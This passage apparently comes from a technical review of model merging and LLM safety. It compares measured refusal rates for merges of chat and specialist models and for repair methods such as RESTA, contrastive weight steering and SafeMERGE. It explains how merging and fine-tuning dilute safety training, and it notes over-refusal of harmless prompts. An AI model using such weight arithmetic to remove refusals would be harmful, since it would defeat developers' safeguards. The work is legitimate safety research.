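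For each merging method, they tried a grid of settings and kept the merge with the highest subject accuracy. They also ran two automatic searches for settings, which the table includes.

| Model | Mistral pair, safe (%) | Mistral pair, science accuracy (%) | Llama pair, safe (%) | Llama pair, biomedical accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned parent | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
| Specialist parent | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
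| Midpoint of the parents | 78.2 | 51.4 | 73.1 | 70.4 |
| TIES, best of the grid | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| TIES, search on subject examples | 61.6 | 52.0 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| TIES, search on subject and refusal examples | 78.1 | 54.2 | 96.0 | 73.6 |
| SLERP, best of the grid | 75.1 | 53.7 | 82.3 | 74.1 |
| SLERP, search on subject examples | 71.9 | 52.9 | 86.0 | 74.2 |
| SLERP, search on subject and refusal examples | 77.6 | 54.0 | 90.7 | 74.2 |

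The TIES merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH2 gave safe answers to 72.7% of the prompts. It gave about 473 unsafe answers, compared with about 147 from Mistral. The Llama merge gave safe answers to 89.3%, but it still gave about 185 unsafe answers, compared with 36 from Llama 3. Both merges beat both of their parents on the subject exams, which is the score someone choosing a medical model would look at.

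The Mistral merge's safety score is 5.5 points below the midpoint of its parents' scores, and the Llama merge's is 16.2 points above. The midpoint is only a rough comparison, because the grid search could select any mixture of the two parents and there is no reason to expect safety to change linearly between them. Still, the two pairs clearly behaved differently. The Mistral merge fell about 70% of the way from its safer parent's score to the other parent's, and the Llama merge fell about 17%.

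Many of MAmmoTH2's safe answers probably weren't refusals. The model learned from ten million questions and answers collected from the web, with no training aimed at refusals, yet 64.8% of its answers were safe. In *SafeEvo*'s tests, which used different prompts and judges, the pretrained Mistral-7B refused only 15.6% of BeaverTails prompts. Many of MAmmoTH2's safe answers may instead have been irrelevant, or harmless replies to fairly mild questions. If so, a model that rarely refuses would score about 60% on this test, and a merge that scores 72.7% has lost more of Mistral's tendency to refuse than a reader would infer from the score.

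### Where the specialists came from

Whether these merges dilute the chat vector depends on which model each specialist started from. According to *Llama3 OpenBioLLM 8B*, the developer aaditya fine-tuned OpenBioLLM from the pretrained Meta-Llama-3-8B. They also trained it on ranked answers with direct preference optimisation, so it may have picked up some refusals of its own, but it never had Meta's.

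MAmmoTH2-7B comes from the pretrained Mistral 7B, according to both *MAmmoTH2* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) and the table of starting models in *MAmmoTH2 7B Plus*, TIGER-Lab's model card for the same family. Hammoud and colleagues also used a third specialist, WizardMath, in a three-model merge. Its developers trained it from "Mistral-7B", the name of the pretrained model, according to WizardLM's *WizardMath 7B V1.1* (2023).

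So none of the three specialists contains the chat vector c of the model that Hammoud and colleagues merged it with. This matters because of how they set up the merge. They take the instruction-tuned model as the starting point and define the task vector as the specialist minus the instruction-tuned model. With the specialist at θ₀ + e, that difference is e − c, and adding λ times it gives

$$\theta_0 + c + \lambda(e - c) = \theta_0 + (1-\lambda)\,c + \lambda e$$

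This merge adds a skill to a chat model but also subtracts a share λ of the instruction tuning. It is the same interpolation as before, with s = 0.

A TIES merge keeps somewhat more of c than the formula implies, because it sets the smallest entries of e − c to zero, which leaves the instruction-tuned weights there unchanged. This may partly explain why TIES preserved more safety than SLERP in the Llama pair, although SLERP preserved more for Mistral. The relative size of the weight changes may also matter, since the larger task vector dominated the merge in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026). Hammoud and colleagues don't report the final merging weights from their searches, so we can't calculate how much of c each merge kept.

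For the Mistral pair, the identity is probably only approximate. Hammoud and colleagues used version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2* traces it to version 0.2 of the pretrained model. The specialists most likely started from version 0.1, which handles shorter texts and uses a different constant for encoding the positions of words. Call the weight difference between the two pretrained versions g. The merge then becomes

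$$\theta_0 + (1-\lambda)(g + c) + \lambda e$$

so the model is left partway between two pretrained versions as well as partway between two kinds of fine-tuning. This could be one reason the Mistral merges lost more safety than the Llama ones. It can't have done much general damage, though, because the grid's best Mistral merges were better at science than either parent.

Hammoud and colleagues describe misalignment as something a merge passes on from an unsafe parent. Their experiment can't distinguish this from dilution of the chat vector, because each specialist was less safe than the chat model and also lacked its chat vector. One useful control would have been to merge each chat model with its own pretrained version at the same merging weights and score the result on the same prompts. Hu and colleagues made merges of that kind from newer models but did not count refusals. Another useful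 control would have been a specialist trained from the instruction-tuned model.

One result of that second kind suggests the opposite. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reported that ten merges of task models tuned from Llama 2 chat gave harmful answers to an average of 0.0% of plain harmful requests.

We would expect this from the dilution identity, because if every parent still carries most of the chat vector, averaging them preserves most of it. (Some researchers also use merging to repair refusals that fine-tuning has damaged.) The result doesn't prove this explanation, since Llama 2 chat might have more robust refusals than Mistral. But for someone deciding whether to merge a specialist, checking which model it started from seems at least as useful as checking its safety score.

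### Choosing merging weights for the subject alone

Grid search is slow, so Hammoud and colleagues also used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the settings. It makes a batch of merges with random merging weights, scores them, and picks weights for the next batch close to those of the best merges. When they scored merges only on examples from the specialist's subject, the TIES merges fell to 61.6% safe for the Mistral pair and 79.8% for the Llama pair. DARE followed by TIES gave 60.6% and 80.1%.

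The worst case was a merge that added WizardMath to Mistral and MAmmoTH2. The three parents were 91.6%, 80.0% and 65.0% safe. These figures differ slightly from the two-model ones, which gives some idea of the measurement error. The best TIES merge in the grid was 76.5% safe, and the merge selected by the evolutionary search was 49.1% safe.

The evolutionary search seems to have lost safety because of how it scored merges, since the grid search ignored safety too. In the grid search, Hammoud and colleagues kept whichever merge had the best subject accuracy. The evolutionary search used questions and answers that the specialists had generated, and it rewarded a merge for predicting the specialist's answers word by word. A merge can do well at this by writing like the specialist, which pulls the weights toward the specialist and away from the chat vector.

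The accuracy figures fit this explanation. The search on subject examples produced a Mistral merge that was both 11.1 points less safe than the grid's and 1.7 points less accurate at science. This comparison slightly favors the grid, because its winners were the merges that scored best on the reported exams. Stronger evidence comes from the Llama search, which Hammoud and colleagues repeated with real exam questions instead of model-generated ones. The resulting merge was 89.7% safe and 73.8% accurate, almost the same as the grid's.

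Most of the fall from 89.3% to 79.8% therefore seems to come from weak examples. The effect also isn't uniform, since the subject-only search produced a safer Llama SLERP merge than the grid did. Across these results, the choice of merging weights can change safety by ten points or more while barely changing the subject score, so a builder who checks only the subject score won't notice the change in safety.

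### Merges less safe than every parent

The three-model merge is 16 points less safe than MAmmoTH2, its least safe parent. This gap of about 275 prompts is far too large to be chance. The two-model Mistral merge, at 61.6%, is also below both parents, but only by 3.2 points, or about 55 prompts, and some of that could be noise.

Publicly released merges can also be less safe than the models they combine. Hammoud and colleagues tested a Hugging Face merge of seven Mistral-based models, which had been downloaded more than 3,000 times by June 2024. The merge was 53.0% safe, while its parents ranged from 61.8% to 93.0% and averaged 77.5%. It wasn't consistently better than its parents at anything else either.

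These effects are possible because merging averages the models' weights, not their safety. Two parents that are safe in different ways can therefore produce an unsafe merge. In a toy example, again with invented numbers, a model refuses harmful requests if either of two weights has moved by more than 0.3 from its pretrained value. Instruction tuning moved the first weight by 0.4, and the specialist's training moved the second by 0.4, so both parents refuse all harmful requests. Averaging the parents leaves each weight only 0.2 from its pretrained value, so the merged model refuses none of them.

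A second possible explanation is that many of MAmmoTH2's answers were safe because the model misunderstood the harmful requests. Merging in half of Mistral's instruction tuning would help it understand and follow more requests. If that half isn't enough to restore the refusals, the merged model would give harmful answers where MAmmoTH2 rambled. The halfway Gemma merge in the previous section may be a similar case, since it followed far more instructions than the pretrained model but scored no better on ToxiGen.

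The third explanation applies to merges of several models. With two specialists that both come from the pretrained model, the general formula that Hammoud and colleagues start from gives

$$\theta_0 + (1 - \lambda_1 - \lambda_2)\,c + \lambda_1 e_1 + \lambda_2 e_2$$

Each added specialist further reduces the coefficient of c. If the two merging weights add up to more than one, the coefficient is negative, and the merge works against the instruction tuning instead of only weakening it. TIES averages the entries that agree, so the actual coefficient depends on how the software scales them. An effect like this may have lowered the three-model merge to 49.1%.

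Subtraction can't fully explain the low safety, however. Hammoud and colleagues also tried LM-Cocktail, which takes a weighted average of the models, with positive weights that sum to one. No part of c can turn negative there, yet the three-model merge was only 62.3% safe, slightly below MAmmoTH2. Reading a few hundred of the merges' answers alongside their parents' would help to separate these explanations. If competence is the main cause, the prompts on which the merge is newly unsafe should be ones where MAmmoTH2's answer was confused. If the toy example is closer to the truth, they should be ones that both parents refused.

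### Adding refusals to the search

Hammoud and colleagues' remedy is to treat refusal as another skill that the merge should keep. They collected harmful questions and the parent models' refusals, then scored each candidate merge on how well it predicted both these refusals and the answers to subject questions. This leaves the parent models unchanged and affects only which of the possible merges the search selects.

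Compared with using subject examples alone, this scoring raised the share of safe responses from 61.6% to 78.1% for the TIES merge of the Mistral pair, from 79.8% to 96.0% for the Llama pair, and from 49.1% to 76.6% for the three models. Subject accuracy rose slightly in both pairs. In the cleanest comparison, which used real exam questions, adding refusals raised the Llama merge from 89.7% to 96.2% safe, while accuracy stayed at 73.8%.

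For these models, the trade-off between refusals and exam knowledge is small. All the Llama merges in the table are between 73.2% and 74.2% accurate, while their safety ranges from 79.8% to 96.0%, so the builder has to look at refusals to pick the right merge. The trade-off does appear near the top of the safety range. When the search on the Llama pair ran for twice as many rounds, safety rose from 96.0% to 97.3%, close to Llama 3's own 97.9%, but biomedical accuracy fell from 73.6% to 72.2%.

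The Mistral results are less encouraging. The best TIES merge scores 78.1%, which is 13.4 points below Mistral and no better than the midpoint between its parents' scores. For the three models, the score rises from 49.1% to 76.6%, but the grid search had already reached 76.6% without any refusal examples (the DARE version did reach 81.1%). The search adjusts only a few numbers. It can reduce the specialist's share, but it can't keep all of both c and e when increasing one reduces the other by the same amount.

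The measurements may also understate the trade-off. The subject tests are multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, which evaluation software typically scores by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options. A model could therefore refuse every medical question in conversation and keep its exam score. Hammoud and colleagues chose merges for how well they predicted refusals and did not check how often the merges refuse harmless requests, so some of the 96% may reflect a merge that refuses too much. Harmless questions about drug doses would have tested for this failure, which users of a medical assistant would notice first.

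### Tests on other families

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of experiment in *LED-Merging* with different specialists, a wider range of models and two other sets of harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests that each model answered harmfully, so lower is safer here.

| Instruction-tuned model and specialist | Instruction-tuned (%) | Specialist (%) | Task arithmetic merge (%) | TIES merge (%) |
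|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and mathematics | 21.5 | 42.0 | 26.5 | 35.8 |
| Llama 3 8B and code | 21.5 | 61.3 | 38.0 | 45.0 |
| Mistral 7B and mathematics | 54.8 | 46.0 | 55.8 | 62.0 |
| Llama 2 13B and mathematics | 28.3 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 39.5 |
| Llama 2 13B and code | 28.3 | 15.5 | 37.0 | 37.0 |

All ten merges gave more harmful answers than the instruction-tuned model. Six scored between their two parent models, and four were worse than both. Three of those four were also worse than both parents on SORRY-Bench, the second set of prompts. The exception was the task arithmetic merge for Mistral, which was only a point worse on the first set.

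The last row is the hardest to explain by one unsafe model making the others worse. The code specialist was the safer parent, with 15.5% harmful answers, but merging it into the chat model raised the chat model's rate from 28.3% to 37.0%. Choosing parents by their safety scores would therefore have failed here. Perhaps the code specialist was safe mainly because it is bad at general conversation, in which case it had few refusals to contribute and diluted the chat model's.

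The mathematics specialist in the first row is MAmmoTH2-8B-Plus. Yue and colleagues report that it comes from the pretrained Llama 3, as Llama-3-8B-Instruct does. Ma and colleagues add both task vectors to the pretrained weights, so c has its own merging weight, which doesn't automatically fall when the specialist's weight rises. That may be why task arithmetic did comparatively well on Llama 3. In this table, TIES never did better than task arithmetic and usually did worse. This may be because TIES discards the entries of c that conflict with larger entries of the specialist's vector.

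Some merges did keep their refusals. Model Stock, another averaging method, produced a merge of Llama 3 and the code specialist that gave 17.3% harmful answers, fewer than Llama 3 itself. The merged model scored 39.0% on a programming test, compared with 42.7% for the specialist. On the Mistral pair, however, Model Stock produced a model that followed instructions so poorly that Ma and colleagues left out its safety score.

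The paper's own method, LED-Merging, estimates which weights matter for each task and drops the weight changes that matter for more than one. The merge of Llama 3 with a code specialist answered 14.8% of harmful requests, again fewer than either parent. The merge of Mistral with a mathematics specialist answered 16.0%, but it solved only 50.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Without the step that separates the two tasks, the Mistral merge answered 63.0% of harmful requests and solved 72.9% of the problems. The mathematics specialist alone solved 75.4%.

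This is a much steeper trade-off than Hammoud and colleagues found. The different tests may explain part of the gap, along with the different methods. A multiple-choice biology exam tests knowledge, which merging seems to leave mostly intact. Solving a GSM8K problem requires several correct steps in a row, and a slightly damaged model is likely to get one wrong. I expect the shallower trade-off to hold for specialists that mainly add facts, but less reliably for those that add a skill.

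### Merging in a reasoning model

Since 2025, many of the models people want to merge have been reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) merged one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had given extra safety training. The safety-trained model gave harmful answers to 8% of HarmBench requests, and the reasoning model to 46%.

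A linear merge of the safety-trained model and the reasoning model gave harmful answers 31% of the time, and a task arithmetic merge did so 40% of the time. Both rates were between those of the parents and above the 27% midpoint. On a harmfulness score from another classifier, however, both merges were worse than either parent, at 2.08 and 2.31, against 1.18 for the safety-trained model and 1.91 for the reasoning model. Both merges were also poor at reasoning, and the linear merge solved 50.4% of GSM8K problems, fewer than either parent.

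Yang and colleagues' own method, which selects particular weight changes from each parent, kept harmful answers at 8%. The merged model solved 86.3% of GSM8K problems, about as many as the reasoning model. It lost a good part of the reasoning model's advantage on the much harder problems of the American AIME competition, solving 33.3% compared with 60.0%.

On HarmBench, the TIES and DARE merges looked even safer, with 2% and 0% harmful answers, but both solved less than 1% of GSM8K problems. The DARE merge had a perplexity of about 506,000 on ordinary text, compared with 9 for the safety-trained parent. It was producing gibberish, which the HarmBench classifier doesn't label as harmful, so ranking the merges at this size by HarmBench score alone would put a broken model first. At 14 billion weights the same methods left perplexity normal, so the collapse isn't a general property of merging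 reasoning models.

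## Restoring refusals by adding or averaging weights

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new training data contains nothing harmful. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on ordinary material such as mathematics, code and legal questions, and 15 of the 16 resulting models refused fewer harmful requests than before. The largest drop was 64.5 percentage points, in a small Llama model trained on code, while training on mathematics lowered refusal rates by a few points at most. If arithmetic on weights can dilute refusals, it should also be able to restore them. Researchers have tried adding a vector that carries safety training and averaging the fine-tuned model with the original.

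### Adding a safety vector

RESTA, short for Restoring Safety through Task Arithmetic, comes from Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* The method starts from an instruction-tuned model θ₀ + c that someone has fine-tuned to θ₀ + c + d. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat d as a mixture of a useful task shift t and some movement away from safety:

$$d = t - \mu v$$

Here v is the safety vector and μ is how far fine-tuning pushed the model against it. Adding v back with merging weight λ gives

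$$\theta_0 + c + t - (\mu - \lambda)\,v$$

If λ equals μ, the damage cancels out and only the new skill remains. A smaller λ leaves some of the damage, while a larger one makes the model safer than it was at the start, perhaps to the point of refusing harmless requests.

The safety vector is the weights of the instruction-tuned model minus those of a less safe copy of it. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid the chat vector because it contains helpfulness as well as safety.

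The equation for d is true by definition, because for any v and μ we can define t as the remainder. An experiment can test the claim that a single v repairs many different fine-tuned models and that each repaired model can still do its task.

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five datasets: general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, plus code and mathematics. They did this once with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and once with low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to them. They made one safety vector for each type of fine-tuning and always added it at half strength. GPT-4 judged the answers to four sets of harmful questions. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the five datasets.

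| Question set | Llama 2 Chat | Low-rank fine-tuning | With safety vector | Full fine-tuning | With safety vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 2.2 | 33.6 | 13.2 | 22.2 | 4.7 |
| HarmfulQA | 1.5 | 18.2 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 1.5 |
| AdversarialQA | 1.5 | 29.7 | 10.3 | 16.5 | 3.6 |
| DangerousQA | 1.5 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 0.8 |

The paper's headline result is that the repair lowers the average across the last three question sets from 18.6% to 5.1% after low-rank fine-tuning and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning. The 5.1% would be 6.2% without first applying DARE to the fine-tuning changes. For full fine-tuning, the published averages for AdversarialQA and DangerousQA, both before and after the repair, are lower than the individual results imply. The table uses the individual results, which give an overall fall from 10.9% to 2.0%.

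CatQA is the least independent of the four tests because Bhardwaj and colleagues used some of its questions to make the vector. But the vector reduced harmful answers by similar proportions on the other three tests, so its effect extended beyond those questions.

After the repair, the fully fine-tuned models were about as safe as the original Llama 2, but the low-rank ones were not. The low-rank code model gave harmful answers to 46.4% of CatQA questions before the repair and 20.9% after it. Half strength was probably too little for a model with a large μ. When the researchers varied the strength on a Chinese model, its safety rose to about Llama 2's level near full strength, and its task performance changed little.

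Adding the vector lowered task scores only slightly, by a relative average of 2.4% after low-rank fine-tuning and 0.5% after full fine-tuning. The biggest drop was on a programming test, where the low-rank code model's score fell from 15.9% to 14.6%, a difference of two problems out of 164. Mathematics scores did not fall.

Recovery was weaker outside English. On a Vietnamese translation of CatQA, the fully fine-tuned models gave harmful answers 45.5% of the time before the repair and 24.1% after it, compared with 10.2% for the original Llama 2. On a Chinese translation, the rate for the low-rank models fell from 55.1% to 37.8%, compared with 15.3% for the original. Bhardwaj and colleagues reported no test on harmless requests, so some of the gain may come from the models becoming too cautious.

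### When the damage is larger

Seth and colleagues tried a similar repair on newer models. They made a vector by giving an instruction-tuned model further safety training, added it to the models, and measured the average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful prompts.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Refusals before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After adding the vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
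| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 |

The vector raised refusals by about 20 points in each of the first three rows, whether fine-tuning had removed 3 points or 29, so it seems to have added a fairly constant amount of refusal. The mathematics model ended well above its original level, while the legal and code models ended below theirs. The pattern didn't hold for the smaller model, which gained far more. Seth and colleagues point out that a higher refusal rate can also mean that a model refuses indiscriminately.

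Refusals are harder to restore after a model has been deliberately fine-tuned on harmful material. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested RESTA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B after such fine-tuning. In one of the three Llama tests, RESTA raised the safe-output rate from 18% to 99%. In the other two it barely changed the rate, which went from 10% to 15% and from 11% to 8%. The Qwen model's safe-output rate never rose above 10%.

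Li and colleagues then trained their own correction on increasingly damaged copies of the model, so that it would work at any level of damage. The correction brought the safe-output rate to 100% in all six of these tests and changed accuracy by at most half a point on models fine-tuned for ordinary tasks. So the damaged models could still refuse after a simple addition to their weights. Either RESTA's vector was the wrong one, or adding half of it was too little.

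### Subtracting two opposed fine-tunes

A safety vector made by comparing a model with one altered copy includes everything the copy learned from its extra training, such as the topics, length and style of the training answers, as well as the loss of safety. Contrastive weight steering, from *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (Fierro and Roger, 2025), instead uses two altered copies, one trained on the desired behavior and the other on its opposite, with otherwise similar data.

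Suppose that the first copy's weights move by b + s and the second's by −b′ + s, where b and b′ are the changes that produce the two behaviors and s is everything that the two rounds of training have in common. The difference between the copies is

$$w = (\theta + b + s) - (\theta - b' + s) = b + b'$$

and s drops out. With only the second copy, subtracting it from the original gives b′ − s, so adding that vector to a model would also subtract the shared part. The cancellation is only as good as the match between the two rounds of training. Anything that differs between them by accident stays in w.

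Fierro and Roger tested this on a model they had trained never to refuse school mathematics questions, which made it too willing to answer harmful requests written in the same style. Adding their vector to the weights brought back refusals of these disguised requests, even though the vector came from a narrow set of plainly harmful ones. They describe the repair as partial, and the model kept what it had learned from fine-tuning. Activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, did not work with the same refusal data. Mixing refusal examples into the original training also generalized surprisingly well, so someone who still controls the training may not need weight arithmetic.

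Their checks for side effects were narrow multiple-choice tests. *C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) has better figures on harmless requests. Kasliwal and colleagues applied a restricted form of contrastive weight steering to six instruction-tuned models, changing only one type of weight table in each layer. They started from undamaged models, so their results show refusals becoming stronger rather than coming back.

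With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a vector for crime raised refusals of harmful prompts from 42.2% to 86.0%, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts on similar topics from 1.2% to 15.4%. A vector for hate speech raised harmful refusals from 61.8% to 79.6%, while harmless ones stayed around 1%. The health vector performed worse, with the model refusing 49.2% of harmful prompts and 13.8% of harmless ones. Cancelling s evidently doesn't ensure that what remains separates harmful from harmless requests. Where these requests are hard to tell apart, as with medical advice, some of what remains is a general tendency to refuse.

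### Averaging with the instruction-tuned parent

The simplest repair is to average a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the instruction-tuned model it came from, as Farn and colleagues do in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. This requires no safety vector or safety data. The result, as derived earlier, is θ₀ + c + λd, which keeps the whole chat vector c and shrinks only the fine-tuning change d.

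The experiments used low-rank fine-tuning on four tasks, with three training runs per task. The WildGuard classifier judged the models' answers to 330 harmful instructions. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 1.2% of these instructions and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 9.1%. The medical and tool-use scores below measure similarity to reference answers, on a scale up to 100.

| Fine-tuning task | Llama harmful, fine-tuned (%) | Llama harmful, merged (%) | Llama task score, fine-tuned | Llama task score, merged | Qwen harmful, fine-tuned (%) | Qwen harmful, merged (%) |
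|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 12.4 | 6.4 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 17.9 | 12.3 |
| Medical | 38.9 | 4.1 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| Code | 11.7 | 4.3 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Tool use | 3.5 | 2.4 | 89.9 | 92.7 | 8.1 | 9.4 |

Merging made the Llama models much safer and slightly better at every task. It did little for Qwen outside the reasoning task, but training on code or tool use had not made Qwen more harmful. The third model, Gemma-2-2B, never exceeded 6% on this test, and merging roughly halved its average.

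The rise in task scores is odd, since the merge scales down the useful part of d by the same factor as the damaging part. The fine-tuning had probably gone further than the tasks required. Farn and colleagues also found that their models did better at an earlier stage of training than at the end. If a task needs only part of the weight change but the harm keeps growing with the rest, undoing the last part reduces the harm with little loss in task performance.

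The medical results also show how much safety depends on λ. The linear merge gave 4.1% harmful answers, while the SLERP merge gave 24.3% and had a slightly better task score (57.9). SLERP between such similar models should give almost the same result as linear averaging, so the two merges probably used different values of λ. Farn and colleagues chose λ separately for each method, by its task score on held-out data. As in the experiments by Hammoud and colleagues, choosing a merge by its task score alone did not ensure that it was safe.

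Averaging also reversed most of the drop in Llama 3's instruction-following score on IFEval that fine-tuning had caused. One would expect this, because averaging shrinks all the changes made by fine-tuning equally.

### Adding the whole chat vector to a specialist

A specialist trained directly from the pretrained model has no chat vector, and averaging adds only part of one. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) add the full vector instead. They describe their method, MergeAlign, as interpolation, but its formula is θ₀ + c + e, with both task vectors at full strength.

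The experiment combined Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two specialist models derived from Llama 3, one for medicine and one for finance. The safety columns give the rates of safe outputs on BeaverTails and on 659 red-team prompts, which people wrote to provoke harmful answers.

| Model | Medicine: BeaverTails safe (%) | Medicine: red-team safe (%) | Medicine: task score | Finance: BeaverTails safe (%) | Finance: red-team safe (%) | Finance: task score |
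|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 67.8 | 29.7 | 61.4 | 79.7 | 53.0 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 99.3 | 98.8 | 58.1 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 70.8 |
| SLERP merge | 95.5 | 92.3 | 62.2 | 96.3 | 92.4 | 73.2 |
| MergeAlign | 99.7 | 98.3 | 61.3 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 74.1 |

MergeAlign matched Llama 3's safety and kept nearly all of the specialist models' average scores. Some scores on individual tests changed more, in both directions. For example, the finance model fell from 74.4% to 67.6% on questions about financial reports but rose from 65.6% to 74.3% on another finance test.

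These results fit the dilution explanation in the previous section. Hammoud and colleagues interpolated the same chat model with a different medical specialist, and the merges from their grid search gave 82.3% to 89.3% safe answers on BeaverTails. Thakkar and colleagues added the whole chat vector and got 99.7%. The specialists, judges and prompts differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but Thakkar and colleagues' SLERP merges were also less safe than their full addition. They suggest that SLERP causes interference because it changes all the parameters. A simpler explanation is that a SLERP merge contains less of the chat vector.

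They also tried SLERP on the medical model with fixed shares, apparently scored on the red-team prompts. The merge was 79.4% safe with 30% of its weight on the instruction-tuned model and 88.5% safe with 70%. A straight line from the specialist's 29.7% to Llama 3's 98.8% would predict about 50% and 78%, so for this pair the first part of the chat vector produced most of the safety gain. By contrast, the Chinese model with the chat vector at half strength still gave unsafe answers to almost half of the insult prompts. I wouldn't draw a general curve from the two SLERP points, because the specialist's share changes along with the chat vector's and a safe answer need not be a refusal. But the contrast between the models suggests that there may be no common threshold.

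Full addition also failed once. With Qwen-2.5 models, MergeAlign made a code specialist safer with little loss of coding ability, but it made a mathematics specialist both worse at mathematics and less safe. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. That would explain the loss of mathematical ability better than the loss of safety. Adding c in full evidently doesn't guarantee that it still works once e has also changed the weights.

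For comparison, the researchers gave the medical specialist safety training directly. Low-rank training brought it to 81.5% safe on BeaverTails and full training to 89.6%, both well short of the merge. The gap probably reflects the quality of the safety training more than any advantage of merging itself. The researchers had a public dataset and one graphics processor, while the chat vector contains Meta's own safety training, which is a good practical reason to merge.

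### Merging only some layers

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, leave most of the useful fine-tuning alone by merging only the layers that look unsafe. For each layer, let C be that layer's part of the chat vector and D the change that low-rank fine-tuning made to it. SafeMERGE computes

$$P = \frac{C C^{\top}}{\lVert C \rVert}, \qquad \rho = \cos(D,\; P D)$$

Multiplying by P stretches D along the directions that instruction tuning changed most and shrinks it along those it changed little. If D lies along the most-changed directions, P barely rotates it and the cosine ρ is near 1. If ρ falls below a chosen threshold, the method replaces D with a weighted average of D and the corresponding change from a safety-tuned model. Djuhera and colleagues train that model separately on public safety data.

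They interpret a low ρ as a sign that fine-tuning moved the layer at right angles to safety or against it. But ρ can't distinguish movement against safety from movement toward it, because flipping the sign of D also flips PD and leaves the cosine unchanged. The cosine can never be negative. A fine-tuning run that exactly reversed a layer's instruction tuning would get the same score as one that reinforced it. So ρ measures how much the fine-tuning change overlaps with the instruction-tuning change, regardless of direction.

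The method still does well in their tests. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful answers to DirectHarm, a set of harmful prompts, followed by task accuracy. "Instruct merge" is their version of Farn and colleagues' averaging method.

| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | RESTA | Instruct merge | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 5.0 / 22.7 | 27.8 / 27.4 | 7.5 / 24.9 | 9.5 / 25.9 | 7.5 / 27.0 |
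| Llama 2 7B, biomedical | 5.0 / 55.2 | 12.5 / 72.6 | 5.8 / 57.1 | 8.1 / 64.5 | 8.1 / 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 11.3 / 73.8 | 28.3 / 78.2 | 11.9 / 74.2 | 13.5 / 77.1 | 8.8 / 78.5 |
| Qwen 2 7B, mathematics | 18.2 / 58.4 | 25.3 / 70.1 | 18.8 / 60.7 | 17.4 / 69.3 | 8.2 / 72.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 14.2 / 54.6 | 22.1 / 77.0 | 18.3 / 56.3 | 17.7 / 65.7 | 10.1 / 78.4 |

SafeMERGE kept nearly all the accuracy gained from fine-tuning, or improved on it. RESTA made the Llama models about as safe as they had been originally but removed most of the accuracy gain. On the biomedical task, fine-tuning had raised Llama 2's accuracy by 17.4 points, and RESTA removed 15.5 of them.

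This loss in task performance is much larger than the one Bhardwaj and colleagues reported. Djuhera and colleagues tested different vectors, which they made from other data because the data behind the original vector was unavailable. Their RESTA models score close to the original models on every task. Their vectors seem to have undone much of the fine-tuning along with the harm, perhaps because of the shared component that contrastive steering tries to remove.

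Unlike RESTA and the instruct merge, SafeMERGE uses a safety-tuned model, which adds new safety training. This explains how Qwen 2 could end at 8.2% harmful answers when the original model was at 18.2%, since the safety-tuned model was at 6.8%. A fairer comparison is with mixing the same kind of safety examples into the fine-tuning data. With Llama 2 on mathematics, this gave 7.5% harmful answers and 26.0% accuracy, compared with 7.5% and 27.0% for SafeMERGE. With Qwen 2 it gave 13.7% and 72.7%, so SafeMERGE still has an advantage there, but a smaller one than it appears to have in the table.

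How much the cosine test contributes is less clear. When Djuhera and colleagues instead chose layers by the size of the change, Llama 3.1 gave 17.4% harmful answers and its mathematics accuracy dropped to 42.1%, far below both the original and fine-tuned models. This is strange, because both models in the merge should be competent. Merging the same number of randomly chosen layers would be a better control, because SafeMERGE changes about half of the weight tables that the fine-tuning altered, and perhaps most choices of half would work.

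### What recovery proves

If adding a vector to a damaged model's weights makes it refuse again, then that addition is enough to restore refusals, but the vector doesn't necessarily mark where the refusals were stored.

The earlier toy model refuses whenever either of two weights is more than 0.3 from its pretrained value. If instruction tuning moves only the first weight, by 0.4, and fine-tuning then reduces that shift to 0.1, the model stops refusing. Adding 0.4 to the second weight restores every refusal, even though the instruction-tuned model had nothing stored there and the damage to the first weight remains.

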